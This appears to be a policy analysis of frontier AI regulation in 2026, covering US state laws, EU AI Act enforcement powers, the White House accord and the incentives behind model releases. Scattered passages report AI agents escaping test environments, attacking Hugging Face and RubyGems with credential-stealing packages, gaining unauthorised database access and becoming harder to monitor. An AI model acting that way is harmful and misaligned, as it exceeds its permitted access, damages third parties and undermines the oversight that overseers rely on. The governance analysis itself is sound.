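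Whistleblowers could raise p considerably. If p were only 0.1, R would need to be almost $1 billion, so much of the laws' deterrent effect depends on somebody revealing what happens inside the company. California and Illinois prohibit retaliation against employees who report a substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that California employees can sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees. Illinois also requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report and inform directors every quarter. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, another law firm.

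Illinois's whistleblower protections mainly cover employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. A salesperson who learned that hospitals were complaining about attacks would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

A developer's published promises may also become evidence in other lawsuits. In New York and Illinois, victims cannot sue a developer for violating the frontier AI laws, but they keep any rights they already had. After an attack, a hospital could sue for negligence and cite the company's failure to follow its own framework. The company would probably reply that the criminals caused the loss, and the New York law expressly preserves its right to argue that someone else was responsible. Damages for a large attack could still be far higher than the fines.

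### Why no state can stop a release

In June 2026 the federal government took Claude Fable 5 offline within hours. None of the three state laws gives officials a similar power, even if a developer reports that its model is dangerous.

From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers only matters such as the company's name, offices, owners and contact people. The rule resembles a licensing requirement, but the laws do not let the regulator reject a statement because a model is unsafe. A company that failed to file would face a civil penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any fees it owed.

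The fees may matter more than the registration because they give each regulator money that doesn't depend on the annual state budget and could pay for engineers who understand the companies' reports. New York's new office, part of the Department of Financial Services, can also write additional reporting rules without another law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that SB 53 has no comparable fee.

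These state laws include no power to stop releases, but they could, since lawmakers have already written stronger bills. SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers of the most powerful models to keep the ability to shut them down promptly and to have annual outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* describes a June 2025 version of the RAISE Act that would have banned developers from releasing a model if they determined that it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The final law left out that ban. Lawmakers had already removed a requirement for outside audits from an earlier draft.

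CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, finds the same pattern more widely, with the strictest proposals failing and modest ones that resembled existing industry practice becoming law. This is evidence about political will, and structural pessimists could reasonably take it as a sign that a powerful industry will keep weakening the rules. It doesn't show that a state with a stronger law would be unable to use it.

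The timetable gives more support to Khodjaev's worry about slow institutions. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the legislature passed the act in June 2025, the governor signed it in December and signed the negotiated amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect in January 2027. That is about 18 months after it passed, in an industry where companies release new models every few months. California was faster, and the main duties in its law began about three months after it was signed.

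### The first year under SB 53

Singer, Bateman and colleagues reviewed California's approach for the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research organisation, in *Trust but Verify* (2026). They see SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence. Companies know the most about their models, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the results. Public bodies are then supposed to check these disclosures. This responds to the dilemma Collingridge described by letting officials learn about risks before they decide on stricter rules.

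The dangers became more concrete during the law's first year. Singer and colleagues cite models that found and exploited unknown software weaknesses or gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Yet they treat basic matters of implementation as open, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. They call the law a critical first step and want California to strengthen outside evaluation, make sure the state receives enough information about serious incidents and prepare for AI that can fully automate AI research.

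California's "trust but verify" approach is weakest at verification. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports from developers and the public, along with developers' confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. SB 53 does not give the office the right to enter a company, question its engineers or test its models. If a developer overlooks an incident, the office may have nothing to check the developer's account against unless an employee or an outsider comes forward.

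The public can check even less, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law and the state did not have to publish an anonymised summary during the law's first year. California's annual summaries begin in January 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. Because there are only a few frontier developers, a detailed description of one incident could easily identify the company, so officials may have to keep the summaries vague.

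Outsiders therefore depend heavily on documents developers write themselves. Moses, who is involved in California politics and wants stronger rules, argues that developers' risk reports consistently underestimate threats and leave out important information. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In the formula for corrective capacity, these measures mostly raise *a*, adding a little to *e* and almost nothing to *r*.

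Hiring may also limit the checking, because the state and the companies it oversees are recruiting from the same small group of experts. After working on the Carnegie report, one of its authors joined the Office of Emergency Services and another joined Anthropic.

In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up work on California's audit laws and to recommend policies on mandatory independent checks, auditors based inside companies, kill switches and wider incident reporting. The recommendations were due on 16 November.

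### The federal challenge to state laws

Federal officials may weaken these laws before the states have much experience with them. In December 2025 the White House issued an executive order against state AI laws. According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, the order relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to states' federal broadband funding.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law. To block one, the Justice Department would have to persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law, or Congress would have to override it, known as pre-emption. The order did not stop New York's governor from signing the RAISE Act later that month, and Skadden reports that Illinois enacted its law despite opposition from the Trump administration. Lawsuits remain a threat, and Moses writes that the Justice Department's AI litigation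 task force is targeting California's laws, among others.

Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan congressional draft of the Great American AI Act, which would create a federal framework and, for three years, pre-empt state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. As of early December, nobody had formally introduced it. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026), who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, expects any bill to face a possible veto from a president who prefers light regulation. Londono sees a chance for Congress to address the main concerns without holding back innovation.

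There is a sensible case for a single federal law, because developers sell the same model in every state and 50 sets of rules could waste money that might otherwise pay for safety work. But the three existing laws share most of their definitions and requirements, so complying with all of them should not cost three times as much as complying with one. California and New York can also let developers meet the incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that is at least roughly as strict. Illinois will accept a federal standard only if it also requires equivalent audits.

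The effect of pre-emption depends on what replaces the state laws. If Congress passed the draft in mid-2027 without an audit requirement, and its ban covered the Illinois law, the country's first mandatory audits of frontier developers could not begin until mid-2030. A federal law that required audits and let the government stop dangerous releases would be stronger than anything the states have enacted.

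California lawmakers introduced several new AI bills on 7 December 2026, and *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) examines two of them in detail. Assembly Bill 1 would build on SB 53. Senate Bill 27 would go much further by limiting how much computing power companies can devote to AI research and development, setting minimum spending on safety and delaying the use of new models in that research. It could also lead to limits on how quickly AI capabilities advance. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who supports both bills, acknowledges that there will be very good objections to SB 27's main provisions.

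Newsweek notes that the draft federal act could conflict with some of California's new proposals. Even without a conflict, a California bill usually takes effect the January after it passes, so one passed in 2027 would normally apply from 2028. Making a bill take effect sooner generally requires a two-thirds vote.

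## The European Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models

The European Commission, the executive of the European Union, can tell a developer to take a dangerous model off the market, a power that no American state has given its officials. It can also demand documents, test models and impose large fines. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the Commission's AI Office does most of the enforcement work.

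The Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models come from the EU's AI Act, which has applied in stages since 2024. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to document them, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. According to The Next Web, the Commission's guidance names four risks: biological attacks, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that for the first year the AI Office could only engage with developers informally.

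### What the act allows

In the European Commission's online text, *Article 91* covers requests for information, *Article 92* covers evaluations, *Article 93* covers corrective measures and *Article 101* covers fines.

| Article | What the Commission may do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | It must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so | The information it has is insufficient to judge compliance, or it is investigating systemic risk |
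| 93 | Ask a developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The measure must be "necessary and appropriate" |
| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer acted intentionally or negligently |

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for evaluations and can give evaluators access to source code, weights, the servers that host the model and everything the developer's own employees can see. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company cannot watch what the evaluators are testing. This would stop a company from tuning its model to the tests, although the model might still recognise them.

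Under Article 93, the Commission can ask for risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. The clause on recalls has no such condition, even though a recall is harsher. A court would probably expect at least as good a reason for a recall, because EU measures have to be proportionate.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the act in July 2026, but the Commission's online text, which marks amended passages, shows no changes to these four articles. The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. It also expanded the AI Office's role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the office gains authority over AI systems built into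 very large online platforms and search engines, and over some systems whose maker belongs to the same corporate group as the underlying model's developer.

The postponement leaves the Commission's powers over models intact, but it delays the requirement for makers of high-risk systems to keep logs and report serious incidents. Some of those reports would have provided evidence of faults in the underlying models.

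### From first suspicion to recall

Suppose the invented hospital break-ins happen in Europe. Three weeks after the model's release, a hospital in Lyon complains to the AI Office, which asks the developer for its misuse records and test results. The developer's lawyers may answer for it, but the Commission can fine the developer if the answers are wrong or misleading.

If the answers leave doubts, the office evaluates the model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. A panel of independent scientists can also prompt an evaluation by sending the office a formal alert. The developer can object to an outside expert who lacks independence.

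If the evaluation confirms that the model can break into hospital networks, the developer has at least ten working days to respond before officials take a measure against it, unless the matter is too urgent to wait. Article 94 of the act adopts this rule from EU product law. During that period, the developer might offer a filter for attack code. The Commission could make the offer legally binding and close the matter without a recall.

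No case has publicly gone past the first step, so the times in this table are rough estimates.

| Step | Developer's main rights | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Reasons, a deadline and legal representation | 1–4 months |
| Evaluation | Reasons for the access requested, and a chance to object to experts | 2–4 months |
| Request for a recall | Ten working days to respond unless the case is urgent, and a chance to offer commitments | 1–2 months |
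| Fine, if the developer refuses | Written preliminary findings, at least 21 days to answer them and access to the file | 6–12 months |
| Appeal | The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine | 2 years or more |

On these estimates, the Commission would request a recall 4 to 10 months after the first complaint, and a fine for refusing would come 10 to 22 months after that complaint. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones in hacking ability by about 4 to 7 months, so the criminals might have an alternative by the time the recall took effect.

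The Commission can move faster in an emergency, possibly within days or weeks. Its procedural regulation allows interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before formal proceedings open. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage, and the evidence must suggest at first sight that the developer has broken the rules. But none of the four articles mentions interim measures, so a developer might argue in court that the Commission had given itself a power the legislature never granted. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model whenever necessary.

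A recall would also cover only the EU market, so criminals elsewhere could keep using the model against the hospital in Lyon unless the developer withdrew it worldwide. No recall could retrieve published weights. The US order against Fable 5 took the model offline worldwide within about a day, but Anthropic received no hearing. The European procedure gives developers far more protection against mistaken orders, but in an ordinary case the public would wait months longer for a justified order.

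### How much a fine would deter

A company with $50 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to $1.5 billion. In the earlier state-law example, a developer gained $100 million by skipping a month of safety testing. The expected EU fine would exceed that gain if the company had more than about a 7% chance of paying the maximum.

The Commission may well impose less than the maximum, because it must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. If the fine were a tenth of the maximum, or $150 million, the chance of paying it would have to exceed 67%. The limit also depends on turnover in the previous financial year, which helps companies that are growing quickly. If turnover had doubled since then from $25 billion to $50 billion, the maximum would be $750 million and the chance would have to exceed about 13%. For a company with less than €500 million in turnover, the higher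 limit is €15 million, or 30% of a year's sales for a start-up that takes in €50 million.

The Commission also relies on fines to enforce a recall, since it cannot turn a model off itself. A developer that expected to earn more than $1.5 billion from a model in Europe might be tempted to refuse and pay the fine. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which in EU competition law accumulate until a company complies, but it sets no rate for them. Open defiance would still be very risky for a company that wanted to keep doing business in Europe, because the Commission could try to fine it again and customers might leave before the dispute was resolved.

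### Requests for information so far

The Commission has publicly used only the first of these powers. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining the power to do so, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose law firm represents AI developers in the EU, writes that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions.

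Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, described the Commission's requests to AI developers in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some leading developers had to explain how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Virkkunen did not name the recipients. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and fine the company for ignoring that one.

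The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed in July then made the questions more pointed. OpenAI's models had targeted Hugging Face. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told journalists that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

By 9 October the Commission had asked both companies for information about the attacks, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, adds that the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. The Commission later asked for more detail on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming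 harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission was preparing to open formal investigations that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Nobody has publicly reported a formal evaluation under Article 92, a recall request or a fine.

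This record is limited, but it is better than no action. The AI Office took about six weeks to move from general questions to specific ones about the incidents, and it did not accept the companies' voluntary accounts as sufficient. It has not yet shown that it can test a frontier model itself or make an unwilling developer change one.

### Incidents the act may not cover

The Commission may first have to establish that the act applies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the act covers models that escape from a test environment. The act exempts research activities, and both companies' incidents took place during tests. But Stanciuc reports that Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

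LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* identifies a related problem in the duty to report serious incidents. Legislators wrote the definition of a serious incident for AI systems, meaning finished products with a particular use. They added the rules on general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared, and never adapted the definition. It covers four kinds of harm:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
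- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition fits the invented hospital case much better than California's does, because the developer would have to report the break-ins if they led to serious harm to a single patient.

The real break-ins fit the act's definition of a serious incident less well. About 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents were involved in the Hugging Face incident and 700 joined the attack, but they caused no physical damage, and "property" in the act appears to mean physical objects. The Commission tries to close this gap in its guidelines by treating serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. LawAI finds that reading persuasive because reporting is meant to keep regulators informed, but the guidelines do not bind companies or courts.

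The act also applies most clearly to models on the EU market. An internal model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage at Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, during the incident, also took part. LawAI thinks Sol's involvement brought the whole incident within the act. If only the internal model had been involved, OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report.

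OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office, but not an incident in May in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software repository, with hundreds of packages. Some of these tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. LawAI suspects that legal uncertainty was at least part of the reason OpenAI didn't report it. The group recommends clearer guidelines that cover near misses, an extension to internal models whose actions affect the EU, and leniency for companies that report everything, similar to what aviation regulators offer. Leniency would make most sense for faults that only the developer can see, because the AI Office is unlikely to find them otherwise.

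### Staff and technical capacity

The AI Office has more than 140 staff. Over 40 of them work in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) puts the enforcement team at 36 in September and reports that eight think tanks had asked for 160 by 2030.

If half of the 40 people evaluated models, and each evaluation took five people three months, the office could complete 16 evaluations a year. That might cover the main releases of four or five developers, but not the updates between those releases or the products that the Omnibus has added to the office's work.

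Recruitment is difficult even with a budget. In Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface says that few AI experts are European nationals, and that many of those move to the United States for higher pay or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels. The Commission can appoint outside experts instead, but it must consider any contracts they have had with the developer in the previous year, which could count against some of the best-qualified people.

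Chatham House, a British policy institute, argues that regulators lack the computing power, expertise and legal authority to examine companies' models independently. The AI Act now provides that legal authority in Europe. It also gives the AI Office a better chance of learning about faults from others, through a complaint tool and a confidential whistleblower tool. Fortune (2026) reports that officials can interview company staff during investigations. Chiodo considers such interviews more useful to an auditor than documents.

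### The code of practice

Developers can show that they comply with the act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI and others have signed it. In 2025 Meta refused to sign, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. The European Commission says that most developers of the most advanced models are now implementing the code.

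The duties underlying the code bind companies whether or not they sign it, so they apply to Meta as much as to OpenAI. The code itself is, as Chatham House says, contested, non-binding and vulnerable to geopolitical pressure. A company that leaves it must show in some other way that it assesses and reduces systemic risks. Signing has a modest benefit, because the Commission must consider commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

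The larger weakness is that companies mostly report on their own compliance. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, a group of non-profits, researchers and members of the European Parliament asked the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about computing power and test results. They also wanted the Commission to be ready to go beyond requesting information and evaluate models, fine developers and remove models from the market. Article 92 already gives officials the access they need to check such claims, so the problem is mainly a lack of staff and willingness.

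### American pressure and delayed releases

Most leading AI developers are American, and Donald Trump has objected to earlier EU fines on American technology companies. Chatham House thinks fear of a US backlash, along with lobbying and worries about growth, has moved the EU away from safety and towards competitiveness. The postponement of the rules for high-risk AI systems is consistent with that view.

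*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Virkkunen promised to keep enforcing the act despite American opposition to international AI rules. Days later, news broke that the Commission was questioning two of America's most prominent AI companies. Requests for information do little harm to American interests, though, and a billion-dollar fine or a recall would test the Commission's resolve much more severely. Officials told the Financial Times in November that they hoped the midterm elections had weakened Trump enough to make a global agreement on AI easier.

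Developers can also resist by releasing models late in Europe or not at all. In 2024 Meta withheld a model that could interpret images from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue, a fifth of it from the EU, would lose about $830 million a month by leaving altogether, so two months away would cost more than the maximum fine. Holding back only the newest model would cost much less, because European customers could keep paying for the older ones.

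Delaying a model's release in the EU can protect Europeans from some harms, since other countries discover the first faults. It does little against hacking, because attackers anywhere can target a hospital in Lyon. It could make Europe less safe if the hospital's security staff had to wait for a model that attackers already had. A developer that stayed out of the EU might argue that the AI Office had no authority over the model, and the office would then know less about it.

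### Flaws in the law and a young regulator

The ill-fitting definition of a serious incident and the uncertainty about internal models are faults in the law's design. More experience will not remove them, but clearer guidelines could reduce them and an amendment could fix them. The EU can legislate fairly quickly when it wants to. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and it became law less than eight months later. This counts against Khodjaev's argument that legislatures are too slow, although much of what the EU did so quickly was to postpone duties.

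The restriction of the Commission's powers to the EU market is harder to remove. The EU could fine a company for what its models do inside Europe, but it can't stop a developer from serving customers in another country without that country's help.

Other gaps exist mainly because the regime is new. The AI Office has had its powers for four months, so it has no precedents for how serious a risk must be before a recall is "necessary and appropriate", and developers cannot yet judge how likely a large fine is. A few decided cases would help with both. The office is short of staff partly because it is new, but the shortage could persist if salaries in Brussels stay far below those at the companies.

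If the Commission opens investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies will probably contest whether the act covers models still being tested. A final ruling could take years, so the Commission could ask the legislature to settle the question for future incidents. In the meantime, it could still evaluate the models both companies already sell in Europe.

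## Voluntary commitments and the 2026 White House accord

The US government left OpenAI and Anthropic to police themselves at about the time the European Commission began questioning them over their models' break-ins. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a short accord on safety controls for frontier models. Elon Musk signed for xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. Duball gives the accord's name as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #83* that Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using his preferred term for AI in general.

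The idea for the accord came out of a conversation between Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and the Speaker of the House at a state dinner the week before, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Zuckerberg wrote and circulated the first draft, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support for it.

### What the companies promised

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

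- The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment (whether they pursue the goals it intended) during training and use. It watches for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensures that models do not break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
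- An independent committee of the board oversees the other layers, receives their reports and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The second layer addresses a weakness that Anthropic's own incidents exposed. The company held records of the January break-in for about seven months without noticing it. A team assigned to test the monitoring might have noticed sooner that nobody was reading those records.

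The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the Super Intelligence Force, a government task force on AI chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. When the task force began work in October, it told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The table shows the dates from the White House statement, as reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

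| What each company should have | By |
|---|---|
| An in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| An outside auditor under contract | 31 December 2026 |
| A published plan, with dates, for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum standards of its own for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent directors (an aim, not a firm promise) | 31 January 2027 |

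These dates mostly concern preparation. A company can meet the December deadlines with a new team, a signed contract and a published plan, and no deadline requires the controls themselves to be fully in place. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the controls are supposed to cover.

### What the accord leaves open

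The outside audit is the most promising part of the accord for finding faults, but the accord barely specifies its terms. Illinois's law, under which annual audits begin in 2028, sets out fuller terms.

| | White House accord | Illinois law |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor may see | Unspecified | All the material the auditor reasonably needs |
| What the auditor checks | Whether the company's controls work, with no common standard for "work" | Whether the company met its legal duties and followed its own framework |
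| When the audit must finish | Unspecified | Every year |
| What the public learns | Unspecified | A summary and a redacted report |
| What follows a bad result | The board committee should ensure that the company fixes the problem | The attorney general can sue over violations |

The developer in the hypothetical hospital case could hire an auditor on 31 December who spends a week reading documents the company has selected, concludes that the controls look sensible and sends the board a private letter. That would apparently satisfy the accord, although it would barely reach the lowest assurance level that Brundage and colleagues define. A company could also commission a far more thorough audit, but customers could not easily tell the two apart.

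If the auditor found that nobody was reading the misuse alerts, the accord would expect the board to get this fixed. But the board would face no penalty for waiting, and the auditor would have no duty to tell anyone outside the company. At Meta, the committee's directors would supervise a chief executive who holds most of the votes that elect them.

Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, is more sympathetic, calling the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but agrees that it leaves questions unanswered. Both descriptions fit, because the companies have accepted the principle that an outsider should check their controls but still choose the details that would make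 the check demanding.

### Companies outside the accord, and the June order

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch at which the other companies agreed the text. Both had joined an earlier set of White House promises in July 2023, which ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) describes. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that Microsoft also signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten British-led principles for responsible AI development, in December 2026. Microsoft's absence from the accord therefore does not mean it objects to pledges in general.

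The Chinese companies that publish the leading open-weight models, such as Moonshot and Z.ai, are outside the accord too. Even if all six signatories kept every promise, the hospital attackers could still use one of those models a few months later.

An executive order from early June 2026 created a separate voluntary scheme for the period before release. If the developer agrees, national security agencies have a 30-day window to examine the models with the strongest hacking abilities. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

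The order against Claude Fable 5 came within days, and Kessler later warned developers who do not follow the June order about the tools at BIS's disposal. The scheme is therefore voluntary in law but somewhat less so in practice. Early access also has limits as a safeguard, since the government had already tested Fable 5 when the bypass surfaced.

### Anthropic's dropped promise to pause

Companies can also make and withdraw promises on their own. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing development if a model's abilities crossed a set threshold and adequate safeguards were not ready. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released a new version without this binding commitment. The company instead publishes roadmaps for its safety work and reports on its models' risks, and plans eventual review by outsiders.

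Holden Karnofsky, who had pushed for the change inside Anthropic for about a year, explained it in a post the same day. *Comprehension Decay Went Live This Week*, a critical response on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes him at length. Karnofsky acknowledged that readers could easily have read the old policy as Anthropic "binding ourselves to the mast", like Ulysses with the Sirens. He thought the arrangement had backfired because a pause would have been "extremely damaging to the company" while bringing "little discernible public benefit", so staff felt enormous pressure to conclude that a model lacked the dangerous ability or that the safeguards would be good enough. He did not say that this pressure had led anyone to a wrong conclusion. He also thought the company could not realistically have met the safeguard requirements for the highest levels in time.

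The critic accepts much of this account but is more pessimistic. In the critic's view, the old policy was easy to understand and looked accountable, but the company had to judge for itself whether it had crossed a threshold, and outsiders had no tools to check its answer. The critic doubts that the new reports will be better, because the same pressures can distort them. The Pentagon also threatened that same day to use the Defense Production Act, a wartime industrial law, against Anthropic, which showed that a voluntary policy offers little protection from a government that wants fewer safeguards. The critic is developing an index of how governable AI systems are, and so has an interest in concluding that better measurement is what is missing.

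Karnofsky's point about pressure is persuasive, because people tend to find reasons to avoid conclusions that would hurt them. But it supports letting an outsider decide whether a model has crossed the threshold at least as well as it supports dropping the pause. An assessor whose income did not depend on Anthropic would feel much less of that pressure. His point about public benefit is harder to answer this way, because it would hold even if the assessment were perfect. If Anthropic stopped and its competitors did not, the public would face much the same risks from the competitors' models.

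### Why a company may release anyway

A simple example from game theory shows the problem. Companies A and B each have a new AI model whose safeguards need another month of testing, and each can wait or release now. The table gives illustrative profits in hundreds of millions of dollars, with A's profit first.

| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A releases** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

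Both companies do better if both wait than if both release, because a serious accident with either model would bring lawsuits and frighten customers away from the whole industry. But if B waits, A earns $400 million by releasing and $300 million by waiting. If B releases, A earns $100 million by releasing and nothing by waiting. A earns more by releasing in both cases, and B faces the same calculation. Both companies therefore release, and each earns $200 million less than if both had waited.

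This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to wait does not by itself change the payoffs. In this example, a company gains $100 million by releasing early, whatever the other one does, so an expected penalty above that amount would make waiting the better choice. The state laws cap the fine for a single violation at $3 million, and the accord has no fines.

Voluntary promises can still work if customers punish a company that breaks them. If a company that released alone lost $200 million in business, its profit would fall from $400 million to $200 million, less than the $300 million it would earn by waiting. Each company would then want to wait if it expected the other to wait, but would still want to release if it expected the other to release, so each would need good reason to believe the other's promise.

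Repetition can help too. Suppose the companies face this choice with every new model, and each will wait until the other cheats and then never wait again. Cheating gains $100 million once but costs $200 million in every later round, because both companies then earn $100 million a round instead of $300 million. Waiting is worthwhile if the chance of another round is always at least one in three. This condition fails if a company believes that the next model could decide the contest permanently, even though frontier developers have released models every few months for years. That belief becomes more plausible as AI does more of the work of building its successors, since a small lead could then grow into a permanent one.

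Both solutions require companies to know whether a competitor has kept its word, which is difficult when much of the relevant work happens inside that competitor. Amodei (2026) proposes embedded evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and presents them as the key step in making promises about pace verifiable. Anthropic committed to that step without waiting for anyone else. It left common limits on the speed of progress to coordination, first among companies in democratic countries and then between governments. Some of the coordination among companies would need government support for legal reasons.

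The model helps explain why Anthropic gave up a unilateral pause in February but volunteered for embedded evaluators in September. A company loses little by letting evaluators in, even if its competitors refuse to, whereas pausing alone puts it in the worst position in the table. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

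Real companies do not always behave like the ones in the table. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the White House meeting, though no law required it to. But OpenAI had disclosed two months earlier that its models had broken out of a test environment, so another accident would have been unusually damaging to the company. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's staff had raised concerns about cybersecurity months before the attack on Hugging Face, and that executives had pushed for faster testing. The incentive to hold back may therefore be strongest just after an accident and weaken over time.

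### Scores for 21 governance instruments

*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) scores 21 instruments, drawn from the wider collection of AI rules, frameworks, declarations and voluntary commitments, against 29 kinds of risk. An instrument got 0 if it did not address a risk, 1 if it only mentioned it, 2 if it contained specific provisions and 3 if it backed those provisions with enforcement. The 609 scores averaged 0.64.

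Franklin also grouped the risks into eight broad categories. At that level, 58% of the scores were 0, 30% were 1, 10% were 2 and 2% were 3. The top scores came almost entirely from two EU laws, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. No voluntary instrument got a 3 for any risk.

The result depends on one person's reading of 21 documents, though Franklin published the excerpts and reasons behind each score so that others could challenge them. The scores reflect what each document requires, not whether anyone complies with it. Franklin finished the exercise in April 2026, before the accord, the Illinois law and the start of the Commission's powers to fine developers.

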